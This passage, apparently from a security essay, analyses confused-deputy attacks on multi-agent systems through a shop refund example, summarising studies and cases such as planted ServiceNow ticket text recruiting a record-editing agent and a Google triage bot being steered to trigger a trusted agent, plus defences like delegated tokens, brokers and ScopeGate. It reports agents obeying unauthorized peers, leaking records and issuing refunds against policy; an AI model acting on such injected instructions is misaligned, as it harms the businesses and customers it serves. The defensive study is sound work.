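Newer models also distinguish between senders in some settings, giving less weight to a peer than to a trusted source. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) describes simulations in which the same text urged an agent to carry out a shutdown, but the prompt's description of the source varied. GPT-5.6 Luna complied in all 16 runs when the source was trusted, 10 of 20 when it was a peer, and 4 of 17 when it was untrusted. Grok 4.7 complied in all six runs with a trusted source and in none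 of six with a peer.

A label saying who sent a message may hardly matter for questions of fact. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports on 64 questions that GPT-4o-mini could answer correctly. After receiving a wrong draft answer, the model switched to a wrong answer in 26.6% of cases when the draft was labelled as a teammate's, 25.0% when it was labelled as coming from an unverified tool, and 28.1% when it had no label. Without a draft, it switched in 1.6% of cases. Labelling the front end's summary as unverified might therefore do little to stop a refund agent from believing it.

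Agents seem especially inclined to obey someone who plausibly belongs in the task. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on everyday chores in simulated apps. In one chore, the user had chosen a new password, and a contact emailed to suggest a different one. When agents received such messages from people with no authority over the task, they complied in 46.2% of runs, compared with 19.5% for instructions planted in a record. Requests that moved money or credentials succeeded about as often as requests for reversible changes.

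The strongest models were not safer. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of the tasks in an undisturbed environment, but 45.6% when it contained such a message. GPT-6 Astra fell from 90.8% to 66.7%. Lia and Dipta tested messages from people and left messages from other agents to future work. But a front-end agent is in much the same position as the contact, because it has a legitimate part in the refund and no authority to decide it.

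*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a similar failure in which agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, disclosed 124 email records, and refused only requests that looked overtly suspicious.

An agent's displayed identity can influence an orchestrator more than the evidence against that agent. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator four sub-agents, one of which pursued a risky goal. Across 16 agent systems, the orchestrator acted on the risky sub-agent's answer in 72.0% of the cases where another sub-agent contradicted it. Swapping the labels that showed each sub-agent's model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky answer. An attacker can fake these labels because the system doesn't verify them. Of the three defences they tested, hiding the labels helped most consistently.

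*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. It tested whether agents would take an action that the software allowed but nobody had delegated to them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100 runs. In one condition, the older Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each did so in nine runs out of ten. But the newer models cited harm or fairness in about 88% of cases, and ownership or scope in only about 28%. A model that refuses because an action looks harmful may still approve a polite request for £60 on the wrong order.

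### When a summary leaves out the warning

A stronger agent may also rely on a weaker one to read for it. In the shop, the refund agent does this whenever it bases a decision on the front end's summary. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, used the coding products Claude Code and Codex to test what gets lost this way. They placed forged records in a collection of files and asked 180 questions whose correct answers were also in the collection. The forgeries could be recognized because they were older than the records they claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

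With one set of forgeries in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 gave the forger's answer in 1 of 180 cases when it read the files itself, and in 75 when it had to rely on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 to read them. It never gave that answer when another copy of Opus 5 read the files, so the errors came from delegating to a weaker reader rather than from delegation alone.

Haiku's summaries mentioned the warning sign in 96 of the 180 cases. Opus gave the wrong answer in 21 of those cases and in 54 of the 84 where the summary left it out. With another type of forgery, omitting the warning sign made no significant difference, so the omission explains only part of the problem. Opus may also have checked less when it delegated, since it took about half as many tool steps.

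The way a false report arrived also affected whether the model accepted it. In a control with identical wording, the model accepted 85% of false reports delivered as a sub-agent's result and 46% of those delivered as a message from a peer.

These tests concern false facts, not permissions, and some other forgeries fooled the strong models even when they read the files themselves. But a refund agent's decision depends on facts such as who placed the order and whether it arrived. In the same experiments, every model resisted a planted text that openly gave orders, while the successful forgeries only looked like records. A false claim in the front end's summary that the customer owns the order may therefore be more dangerous than an instruction to pay. The missing check is to look up the order in the shop's own database.

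### ServiceNow's agents recruit each other

In November 2025, AppOmni published a test in which a harmless request to one agent triggered a more powerful one. Aaron Costello, who also found BodySnatcher, ran it on Now Assist, the AI agents in ServiceNow's business platform. He set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One sorted support tickets into categories, which only required reading them. The other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and change records.

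The attacker in the test was a user with few permissions, who could file tickets but not read other people's. The attacker filed a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The administrator later asked the first agent to categorize the ticket. The agent treated the instructions as part of its task but had no tool to carry them out, so the platform found another agent that did. This Record Management agent opened a ticket that the attacker had no permission to read and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

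The attacker never contacted either agent, and the administrator did nothing unusual. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

Three default settings made the recruitment possible:

- The platform's language model supported discovery, the feature that lets agents find and use one another. Both of the models that customers could choose did.
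- The platform put agents in the same team if a company deployed them to the same channel, and agents in a team could call on each other.
- The platform marked an agent as discoverable when a company published it.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello also told The Hacker News that it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". But AppOmni says that companies often didn't realise the platform had grouped their agents, and those companies could hardly have accepted the risk knowingly.

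By default, ServiceNow's agents ran with the permissions of the user who had started the interaction, a rule that the Slack assistants in Beede's tests broke. The rule gives good protection when an ordinary customer starts the conversation. If that customer's assistant reads a planted instruction, the agents behind it can misuse only the customer's own permissions, which may cover a single order.

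The rule fails when the person who starts the conversation has broad permissions and the text comes from someone else. The administrator was allowed to read the protected ticket and to edit the attacker's, so both steps passed the permission check. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, (administrator, protected ticket) ∈ R, so their condition for a confused deputy does not hold. It holds only if the requester is taken to be the attacker, who wrote the description, because (attacker, protected ticket) ∉ R. The system treated everything the agents did as the administrator's request, so it did not check the attacker's permissions.

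Either of two checks would have stopped the copying. One, proposed by Ji and colleagues, is whether the agent needed to read a second ticket to categorize the first. The other is whether everyone who could read the attacker's ticket was also allowed to read what the agent was about to write there. The second check is easier to enforce because the platform already stores who may read each ticket.

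Customer support is unusually exposed to this problem because its staff routinely read text from strangers. An employee with permission to refund any order may ask an assistant to summarise the morning's complaints. If one complaint contains an instruction and the assistant follows it, the assistant could refund any order in the shop, even if it is correctly limited to the employee's permissions.

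AppOmni recommends requiring a person to approve each action by a powerful tool, and keeping harmless agents and powerful ones in separate teams. Approval would have given the administrator a chance to notice an unrelated ticket. But *Risks and Controls* warns that people who get many approval requests start approving them by reflex. AppOmni also recommends monitoring, which it sells. Its article describes a working demonstration but doesn't report how often the attack failed.

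### A trusted account in Google's repository

ServiceNow's second agent accepted tasks from any discoverable agent on its team. In a case at Google, the stronger agent checked who was calling it, but the weaker agent passed the check.

*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Pillar Security found in the agents that helped run a Google repository on GitHub. The repository holds the Python code for the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's toolkit for building agents. Anyone can propose a change to this public repository, and Google's maintainers decide whether to merge it.

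A triage agent read proposed changes from the public and could add labels and comments. A second agent carried out requests left in comments, but only those from trusted accounts, such as project members and collaborators. Google had connected the triage agent to an ordinary user account, adk-bot, and made that account a collaborator, so any comment by the triage agent counted as coming from a trusted account.

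An outsider who could influence what the triage agent wrote could make it call the second agent. The triage agent at first ignored Lisichkin's attempts because it had instructions to follow the project's contribution guidelines. It complied once the planted text presented the call as a normal part of triage, much as task framing raised the attempt rates in most of Mellafe Zuvic's tests. The second agent checked which account had posted the comment, but not whether a trusted person had decided to make the request.

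Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The configuration was real, and another researcher had already shown on the live repository that planted text could appear in the triage agent's comments. But Lisichkin demonstrated the complete chain on a copy, and the article reports no actual attack on Google. AppOmni had shown a similar chain on a commercial product nine months earlier, so whether this case was the first depends on what counts as production.

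The second agent's access token allowed an attacker to edit other people's comments, post reviews under the name of GitHub's automation account, and change labels, but not to merge code. An attacker could have combined these permissions to make a harmful change look as if a maintainer had requested a review and the change had passed. A maintainer would still have had to believe this and merge the change.

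Days after the discovery, the project added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed problem reports from the public, and the other wrote code fixes when a trusted person asked. The first also posted as adk-bot, so it could trigger the second. This was potentially more serious because the second agent's environment held adk-bot's long-lived access token and a key to a Google Cloud project. Lisichkin could not tell from outside whether the token allowed changes to the main code.

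Pillar reported both problems on 2 and 5 June 2026, and Google accepted the reports within a day or so. For the first problem, Google strengthened the repository's protections and credited Pillar, but paid no reward because the attack required someone to deceive a maintainer into merging the change. For the second problem, the vulnerable automation was gone by 2 July. Google rated the impact as reduced because code had to pass an internal import and review before it reached the codebase. Google confirmed the fix on 21 July and had not yet decided on a reward when Pillar published on 3 August.

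Google's assessment is fair about the final damage, because the human review didn't depend on either agent. It applies less to the gate in front of the stronger agent, which failed completely. Lisichkin argues that a public triage agent and a maintainer-only agent are each reasonable on their own, and that the danger came from connecting them.

ADK's repository is used for software development, and its agents communicate through public comments, which few support systems use. But a support system can have the same kind of gate, one that relies on which account a message comes from. Suppose the shop's front end writes its case notes through a staff account, and the refund agent acts on any note from staff. A customer who can influence the wording of a note can then produce an approval that really comes from a staff account. A lookup in the company's records would have exposed the false approval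 in the $4,200 refund case that Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe, but here it would find the note and confirm the approval.

Giving the front end its own account, which other components don't treat as an employee's, would close that route. Lisichkin recommends separate accounts for agents in general, with the narrowest possible permissions. The refund agent would still need to get the customer's identity from the login system.

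At Google, the damage was limited because a person had to merge the code and an internal review followed. A shop that pays small refunds automatically has no equivalent step, so it sends the money as soon as the refund agent accepts the request.

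## Limiting what each component may do, and for whom

The possible loss depends on what the refund agent's credentials allow, however easily another agent can trigger it. In the shop, they cover 50,000 orders because nobody could know in advance which order a customer would ask about. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes this as typical. Companies configure an agent once, with credentials for every tool its role might need, and the agent holds all of them during every task. The alternative is to give the agent very few credentials in advance and issue others when a particular customer's request requires them.

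### From standing rights to rights over one order

Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels: which tools a model can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what values the call contains, how much data comes back, and what authority a sub-agent receives. A shop that starts with one powerful service account can introduce these limits gradually.

Limiting an agent's permissions can begin with separating read access from write access. An agent that answers delivery questions needs to read orders but not refund them, so its credential can be read-only. Developers sometimes grant broader access anyway. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *MiniScope* that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permission to change and delete messages, although its interface advertised only reading. A read-only agent can still leak data, as Zenity's replica of a support agent did.

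Each agent also needs its own identity. If the router and the refund agent share a service account, the payment program can't accept requests from one and refuse them from the other. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), a draft by engineers from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, requires each agent to have exactly one identifier and a cryptographic credential that proves it controls that identifier. The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credentials. The software around the model attaches them to each call, so injected text can't get the model to reveal them.

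The same draft calls static API keys, the fixed secret strings that programs use to log in, an antipattern. They usually stay valid for a long time, and anyone who copies one can use it. The shop should replace them with credentials that expire quickly. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an agent that reads performance data from a cloud service, queries a database, files tickets and alerts staff over Slack. If the agent holds standing credentials for all four services, an attacker who takes it over can reach them all. Hartman proposes a broker, a separate program that issues a credential for one action at a time, such as a 60-second token that can only read the performance data.

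Short token lifetimes protect well against theft but only weakly against confused deputy attacks. According to Hartman, they would leave an attacker with a single token that is about to expire. This is true of a thief who copies the token and leaves, but an attacker who still controls the agent can make it request another. Hartman's broker checks every request against policy and sends the riskier ones to a person, but a refund agent requests refund tokens all day, and a request for the wrong refund looks like any other.

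To deal with the confused deputy, the shop has to bind the credential to the verified customer and the order:

allowed = what the refund agent may refund ∩ what this customer may have refunded

The intersection (∩) contains only the actions that both the agent and the user are permitted to take. The refund agent may refund 50,000 orders and the attacker is entitled to a refund on at most one, so the intersection contains at most that order. Hardy's compiler, by contrast, could open a file if either of the two parties it acted for had the right to.

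The last step is attenuation, which means narrowing a permission each time a component hands it on, so that it can never grow. If A₀ is everything the customer may do through the shop, A₁ is what the front end hands to the refund agent, and A₂ is what the refund agent hands to the payment program, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂.

The customer may cancel orders, change an address and ask for refunds. The front end passes on only the right to ask for a refund, and the refund agent passes on only the right to have £40 refunded on one order. In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, the read-only limit existed only in the word "summarize", and the orchestrator dropped it. Attenuation would have made the limit part of the credential, so the finance sub-agent could not have paid anyone.

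### A token that names the customer and the agent

Most companies would build this on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service on somebody's behalf without knowing their password. The program presents an access token, a credential that an authorization server issued after the person logged in. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can exchange one token for another suited to the next service in a chain.

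The refund agent can act for a customer through impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the payment program receives a token that identifies only the customer, so it can't distinguish the agent from the customer. With delegation, the token identifies the customer as its subject and the agent as the current actor. Delegation suits the shop better because the payment program can check both that the customer owns the order and that the agent's job is refunds, and the log records both the customer and the agent.

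Leaving out the router, a request would travel like this:

1. The customer logs in, and the software around the front-end model receives a token for that customer's account. The model never sees it.
2. The front end's software trades this token for one that only the refund agent accepts, and sends it with the refund task.
3. The refund agent's software trades that token for one that only the payment program accepts.
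4. The payment program checks that the token is genuine, current and intended for it. It then looks up who owns the order and compares the owner with the customer in the token.

| | Token for the refund agent | Token for the payment program |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The logged-in account | The logged-in account |
| Current actor | Front-end agent | Refund agent |
| Earlier actor | None | Front-end agent |
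| Permission | Ask for a refund | Pay a refund |
| Lifetime | A few minutes | 60 seconds |

An attacker may still get the front end to request a refund on a stranger's order, and the refund agent may still approve it. But the token identifies the attacker, so the comparison in the last step fails. The conversation can't change the account in the token, because it was set at login.

The standard by Jones and colleagues allows the new token to be narrower than the old one, as in their example of a one-minute token for a back-end service, but doesn't require it. An authorization server can therefore comply while returning equally broad tokens at every hop. The standard also forbids services from using the earlier actors in an access decision, so the payment program can record that a request began in the public chat but can't use that record to apply a stricter rule. Tokens derived from a customer's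 login may keep working after the customer logs out, though this matters little if they last only 60 seconds.

### Forwarded tokens and capabilities

Forwarding one token through the whole chain is less work than trading tokens at every hop, but it gives components more access than they need. If that token belongs to a broad service account, every component that receives it can refund every order, and the £3 million exposure returns. Forwarding the customer's own login token is less risky because it still identifies the right customer, but each component can then do everything the customer can. A component that only checks delivery dates could use the token to change the delivery address.

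Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes another danger, token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for a different service and forwards it unchanged. The downstream service may be designed on the assumption that the server has already checked the token, or it may treat the request as the server's own. In either case, it acts on authority that nobody granted for this purpose, which is a confused deputy problem. Investigators may also find the wrong source for the request in the logs.

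Even a well-made OAuth token keeps the permission separate from the name of the resource. The permission is usually a label such as "refunds", whose meaning each service defines for itself, and the order number arrives in the call. The payment program has to check that the order belongs to the customer. If its programmer forgets this check, an attacker can use a valid token to refund a stranger's order.

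A capability closes this gap because it specifies the order it applies to. After checking the login, the shop's order system could issue a capability that permits a refund of up to £40 on that order, and the refund agent would have no capability to present for a stranger's order. Some designs also allow attenuation, in which any holder can add restrictions to a capability, without a call to a central server. *Delegation Without Trust* cites two kinds of token that work this way, macaroons and Biscuit, and no holder can remove the restrictions once they are added.

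The order system still has to issue the right capability. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that fixes a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any file or tool output. Text planted in a file therefore can't raise the ceiling. An agent that delegates part of the work proposes how much authority the helper should get, but that authority must stay within the ceiling. A coding tool sets the ceiling from the opening request. A shop can also set it at the start, but has to use the login and the order records, because the person making the request may be the attacker.

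### The current rules and the standards work

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most common way to connect agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six changes to the protocol's authorization rules and describes them as refinements of established OAuth practice.

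Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A server that supports it must check that each token was issued for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other token. *Authorization* recommends least privilege but doesn't require it. Clients, the programs that connect an agent to a server, should start with few permissions and request more when a call fails for lack of them. But if the server doesn't specify which permissions it needs, the client requests every permission the server lists.

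When a client requests more permissions, it should also request all the ones it requested before. An assistant that reads an order and then makes a refund therefore ends up with a token for both, and can carry the refund permission into the next task. This rule spares people repeated approval screens, but it works against least privilege because the client accumulates permissions over a conversation.

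According to *Delegation Without Trust*, the protocol also doesn't narrow authority at each hop between agents or keep a record that traces authority back through a chain of agents to a person. The paper cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, over 40% of which offered tools with no authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. A shop can't assume that a tool is safe to connect because it uses the protocol.

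Work on a common standard for agent identity has not produced a finished one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, hosts most of it. According to IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* page, a working group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a version of its own. Other proposals come from individuals:

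- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent the acting agent across different kinds of token.
- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, proposes rules for consent and for narrowing an agent's authority through token exchange.
- Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed a way for users to authorize agents directly, but their draft expired in February 2026.

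Hartman, who proposes a broker in another of these drafts, counts more than 20 individual submissions. A shop that controls all its own components can decide how its tokens identify an agent without waiting for agreement among the drafts. The lack of agreement matters more when the refund agent and the payment program come from different suppliers.

### The £3 million, recomputed

Once the payment program checks each order against the logged-in customer, the front end's reach depends on who is chatting:

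reach(front end, attacker) = 50,000 orders ∩ the attacker's orders = 1 order = £40

This reduces the exposure to one 75,000th of the original without any improvement in the model. The attacker could still get the £40 even if the returns policy forbids it, because the check only establishes ownership.

In case the binding fails, the shop can set a separate cap on automatic refunds of £2,000 a day, or about 33 refunds at the average of £60. If the binding failed completely, an attacker would then need 1,500 days to trigger the full £3 million in refunds. The total loss would depend on how soon somebody noticed, and ten unnoticed days would cost up to £20,000.

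| What holds | Largest loss | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither limit | £3 million | Code still stops refunds above the order's price |
| The binding | £40 per attacker's account | The login is genuine, the ownership records are right, and no order can receive two full refunds |
| Only the ceiling | £2,000 a day | All agents share one counter, it includes payments in progress, and no agent can reset or raise it |

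The assumption that no order can be refunded twice is easy to overlook. If the payment program doesn't mark an order as refunded, an attacker can claim the same £40 repeatedly, and the binding will approve each claim. Without the shared counter, five copies of the refund agent would each keep their own count, and the real ceiling would be £10,000. If the same code performs both checks, one bug may disable both.

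The ceiling is useful even when the binding works as designed. As the Instagram breach showed, attackers can take over accounts by the thousand. If they stole 1,000 accounts, each with one £60 order, every refund would pass the ownership check and the refunds would total £60,000. The ceiling would spread those refunds over 30 days.

The ceiling also delays honest customers. If they return 5% of the 50,000 orders over a month, that makes about 83 refunds a day, worth £5,000, and 50 customers a day would have to wait for a member of staff. An attacker could delay more of them by using up the day's allowance early in the morning. A higher ceiling would delay fewer customers but allow a larger loss.

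### A broker that assumes the model is hijacked

*Delegation Without Trust* tests how much an agent can do when an attacker controls everything its model writes. It counts a system as well governed only if the agent still can't exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, can't use a stolen credential from another program, and leaves a record that shows who was responsible. The paper derives eight requirements from this standard. The most important is that software outside the model makes every authorization decision.

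The paper tests a runtime built to imitate existing practice, with one broad credential for every agent and a model that decides what is allowed. The runtime had no other protection, so it inevitably failed against all four kinds of attack in the test. The paper also assesses four widely used products by running LangGraph, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading the MCP rules. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements, and MCP met some of them, mostly in part. None of the first three claims to be an authorization system, and developers can add their own checks. Mellafe Zuvic, whose ScopeGate checks individual calls, independently found the same gap in LangGraph.

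The paper's remedy is a broker of about 160 lines of Python. Each agent has its own identity, and at every handoff the broker issues a new, short-lived token with narrower permissions that only the receiving agent can use. The broker checks the token on every tool call without consulting a model. It blocked the four attacks and 11 more aimed at its own design, and it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

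In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent with a shared broad credential could take all 8,100 possible actions. With the broker, it could take only the actions in its delegated task, 1.5 on average. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is too short a delay to justify leaving it out.

The average of 1.5 is low mainly because the scenarios specified each sub-agent's task as a short list of actions and the broker limited the sub-agent to that list. No language model was involved. The forgery test shows that the signature check works, but not that a company would write the right permissions into the tokens. The important result is that a sub-agent's reach stayed limited to its task however large the system was. If the shop grew to 500,000 orders, a refund agent limited in this way could still refund only one of them in the attacker's conversation.

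The broker also depends on identities that an attacker can't fake. In one test, an attacker who could present another agent's identity successfully used that agent's stolen token, as expected. The paper's two authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code.

### Computing the smallest set of permissions

The broker needs a list of permitted actions, which a customer's request doesn't include. MiniScope, a system from Zhu and colleagues at UC Berkeley and IBM, works out part of this list automatically. It sits between an agent and services such as Gmail or Slack and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

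Each of these services already groups its functions into OAuth scopes, which are named permissions such as "read calendar". MiniScope reads the documentation and ranks one scope above another if it covers all the same functions and more. When a user asks for something, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. A solver then chooses scopes so as to

minimise Σ cost(s) · x(s),

where x(s) is 1 if it chooses scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and at least one chosen scope must permit each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of functions it unlocks. Suppose a plan has to read an order and refund it. The scope "read orders" unlocks five functions, "refunds" unlocks three, and "manage orders" unlocks 20, including both that the plan needs. The solver chooses the first two, at a cost of 8 rather than 20. Real services need a solver because their scopes overlap. In Google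 Calendar, more than one scope permits 24 of the 37 functions.

When the agent needs a scope it doesn't already have, MiniScope prompts the user to approve it once, for the session, or permanently. It then checks every call against the approved scopes. If planted text makes the agent add a deletion to its plan, the user sees an unexpected request for a broader permission and can refuse.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, comparing it with an unrestricted agent and an agent that asked a second language model to choose the permissions. For requests that involved several applications, the unrestricted agent took 4.9 seconds, MiniScope took 5.2, and the agent with the second model took 20.5. Using the second model also cost about $0.063 more per request. Commercial models found the smallest set of permissions 70% to 83%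 of the time, and open models did so 20% to 34% of the time.

The solver also showed that six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors had more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Notion connector, for example, had access to 32 functions but needed only 13. These connectors could drop the excess permissions and still do everything they advertise.

The main drawback for users is interruption. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. A simulated user told to be security-minded had to confirm four times as often when every function needed its own approval. The study doesn't report how many people would tire of the questions and choose "always allow" for a scope, after which MiniScope can no longer stop that scope from being misused.

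Which set of permissions is smallest also depends on how the solver measures size. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one smallest set. Two sets can be the same size even though neither contains the other. Counting functions also treats them all as equally dangerous, so a scope with one function that deletes records would count as smaller than a scope with ten that only read them. Zhu and colleagues allow for other measures, and a shop would want one that gives refunds a high weight.

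MiniScope alone would not protect the refund system. It controls which functions an agent may use but not the values in a call, so an agent with the "refunds" scope could refund any of the 50,000 orders. Zhu and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover misuse within a granted scope, and they tested only single agents. They also trust the user's intentions, which is reasonable when people connect an assistant to their own email. In the shop, however, the person chatting may be an attacker, who would approve a broader permission. The shop would have to give the approval itself, through a policy or a member of staff.

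### Where narrow permissions fall short

Account recovery is the hardest case for a design that ties everything to a verified customer, because somebody who can't sign in has no login token. A company can give recovery its own agent, with permission to start the process for one account and no access to orders or payments. Giving the recovery tool standing authority over every account would repeat the original mistake. The process continues only if the person proves they own the account, and the login system issues a token only after that. An attacker could still get past a weak ownership check, but a failure in recovery wouldn't directly expose the refund system, and a daily limit on resets would contain the damage much as the £2,000 ceiling does.

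Narrow permissions also block people with a good reason to ask, such as someone returning a present that another customer ordered, or a daughter sorting out a delivery for her father. If such cases make up 5% of the shop's 83 daily refunds, the binding sends about four people a day to staff. The ceiling sends about 50, so it causes most of the extra work. Surapani and colleagues recommend judging a least-privilege system by its false refusals and its burden on users as well as by the attacks it stops, and they report that the field has no agreed way to do this.

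Every handover also moves the decision to an employee, who may have permission to refund any order and may be as easy to persuade as the agent. The shop gains little if its staff approve whatever the agent had to refuse, so staff need the same ownership check, with a recorded exception for gifts. Managers may also respond to complaints by widening the agent's permissions until the refusals stop. Zhu and colleagues write that people who build their own agents often do something similar, granting full access because narrower permissions are complicated to set.

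An agent limited to the customer's own permissions can still harm that customer, because planted text may trigger an action the customer is allowed to take. For example, if an assistant answering a question about a parcel holds a token for everything the customer may do, planted text could lead it to cancel the customer's other orders. For the same reason, the administrator's permissions gave no protection in AppOmni's test of ServiceNow.

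Tokens with narrower permissions reduce this harm. A token for the parcel question needs only read access to one order, so it can't be used to cancel anything. But when the customer wants to cancel one of two orders, the assistant needs a token that allows cancellation. If planted text can influence which order the token covers, the assistant may cancel the wrong one. The shop can avoid this by having the customer choose the order on a web page outside the conversation, then issuing a token for that order alone.

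## Checking each action outside the model

A token for one order limits which order the refund agent can act on, but it may not limit how much the agent can pay, to which card, or how many times. A language model writes the call that contains those values, so a program outside the model has to check the finished call and either allow or block it.

### A tool on the menu is not permission to use it

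Many companies control an agent by choosing which tools the model may call, a method known as tool exposure. This reduces harm. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested six models on simulated support tasks, ten times each. In one task, the user got ordinary help and then pressed the agent to delete other people's accounts. A destructive call ran in 23 of 60 trials when the model had every tool, and in none when the session left out the administrator's tools.

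In another task, the user demanded an immediate refund of $1,200, which the agent should have referred to a colleague. The refund tool could not be removed because support agents need it. With all tools exposed, the agent issued a refund in 54 of 60 trials. A specialist agent with only the support team's tools and instructions did much better, but it still paid an unrequested $500 in six trials, and no code would have stopped it from paying the full $1,200.

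Stettler and colleagues, who sell an access-control product called Skilder, also tested a simulated version of it with a $500 cap on each refund. No refund above $500 went through, but only one trial included an attempt to exceed the cap, so the best reason to trust it is that the check is a simple comparison of two numbers.

The cap is a small piece of per-action authorization. Permission to call the refund tool does not authorize a model to refund a particular order to a particular card. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, make the same distinction at every point where a request crosses from one system to another. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a document without being allowed to send it to anyone.

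Software can check that the amount in a tool call is a number and the order number is a string of digits. These format checks can't establish whether the customer is authorized to act on that order, because another customer's order number would also pass.

### What three toolkits check by default

Developers rarely write the code between a model and its tools from scratch. In a June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of specific versions of three widely used packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company's services. Mellafe Zuvic looked for code that checked the specific values in each call the model had produced against a policy and refused the call if the check failed.

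By default, none of the three did:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model gives, usually check the shape of the input, and run the tool. Developers can attach code that observes the call, but what that code returns doesn't veto it.
- LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and calls it with the model's values. If the tool doesn't exist, the model receives an error message, and nothing records a possible attack.
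- Stripe's toolkit lets a developer list the permitted actions and restrict the access key. Within those limits it forwards the amount, customer and payment reference that the model chose.

Developers can add a check, such as approval by a person, to any of these packages. According to the audit, a developer who connects a refund tool and accepts the defaults lets the model decide whether to issue a refund. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a fixed, simulated model output containing a request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code carried out the change on a mock merchant system, and a companion test found the same gap in LlamaIndex.

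The audit's evidence on Stripe comes only from reading the code that runs on the developer's side. The audit did not test any live service or cover Stripe's remote servers, which may apply their own checks. It also did not report any of the findings as a registered vulnerability, because the packages work as documented and leave authorization to the developer.

### ScopeGate on a refund

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a short program that sits between the model and the tools. Given the proposed call, trusted facts about the session, and a policy, it returns "allow" or "deny" without using a model to decide.

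Suppose the attacker from the earlier sections has logged in, and the shop has built a policy for this conversation from the login and order records. The attacker's only order cost £40.

| ScopeGate's check | The shop's rule | A call it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Known tool | The policy lists only the refund tool | Issuing a gift card |
| Allowed values | The order is the customer's own, and the card is the one that paid | Refunding the stranger's order |
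| Money ceiling | The amount is a real number from £0 to £40 | Paying £1,000 on the £40 order |
| Protection against repeats | The session supplies a trusted key that identifies this refund | A payment with no such key |
| Denial by default | Every earlier check passed without an error | A call that crashes the checking code |

The stranger's refund fails at the second check, whatever the attacker told the assistant and however the front end summarized it.

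Before relying on the published algorithm, a shop would need to add a rule that compares the refund amount with the price of the particular order. The algorithm compares each value with its own list and applies one ceiling to the whole tool. If a customer had a £40 order and a £900 order, both would be on the list and the ceiling would have to be at least £900, so a £900 refund on the £40 order would pass.

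To prevent repeat payments, ScopeGate checks that a key is present, but the payment program must also record the key and refuse to pay on it twice. The key should be derived from the order. If the software generates a new key for every call, an agent that retries after a lost reply could pay the same refund again, because each call would have a valid key.

In the tests, ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks, which included altered tool names, disguised characters and malformed amounts. Another model, GLM-5.2, then attacked it for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls. In a simulated payment service, two of the low-cost models that did badly in Mellafe Zuvic's 27-model sweep attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every payout.

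These are small numbers, and if the attempts were independent trials, zero successes in 29 would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%. But fixed code gives the same answer to the same call every time, so a success rate is a poor way to judge it. The important question is whether a bug exists, because an attacker who found one could use it without limit. The 48 attacks exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which checked whether the amount was above the ceiling. A special value that means "not a number" is never above anything, so it passed. The current version checks whether the amount is within the range, so it rejects that value.

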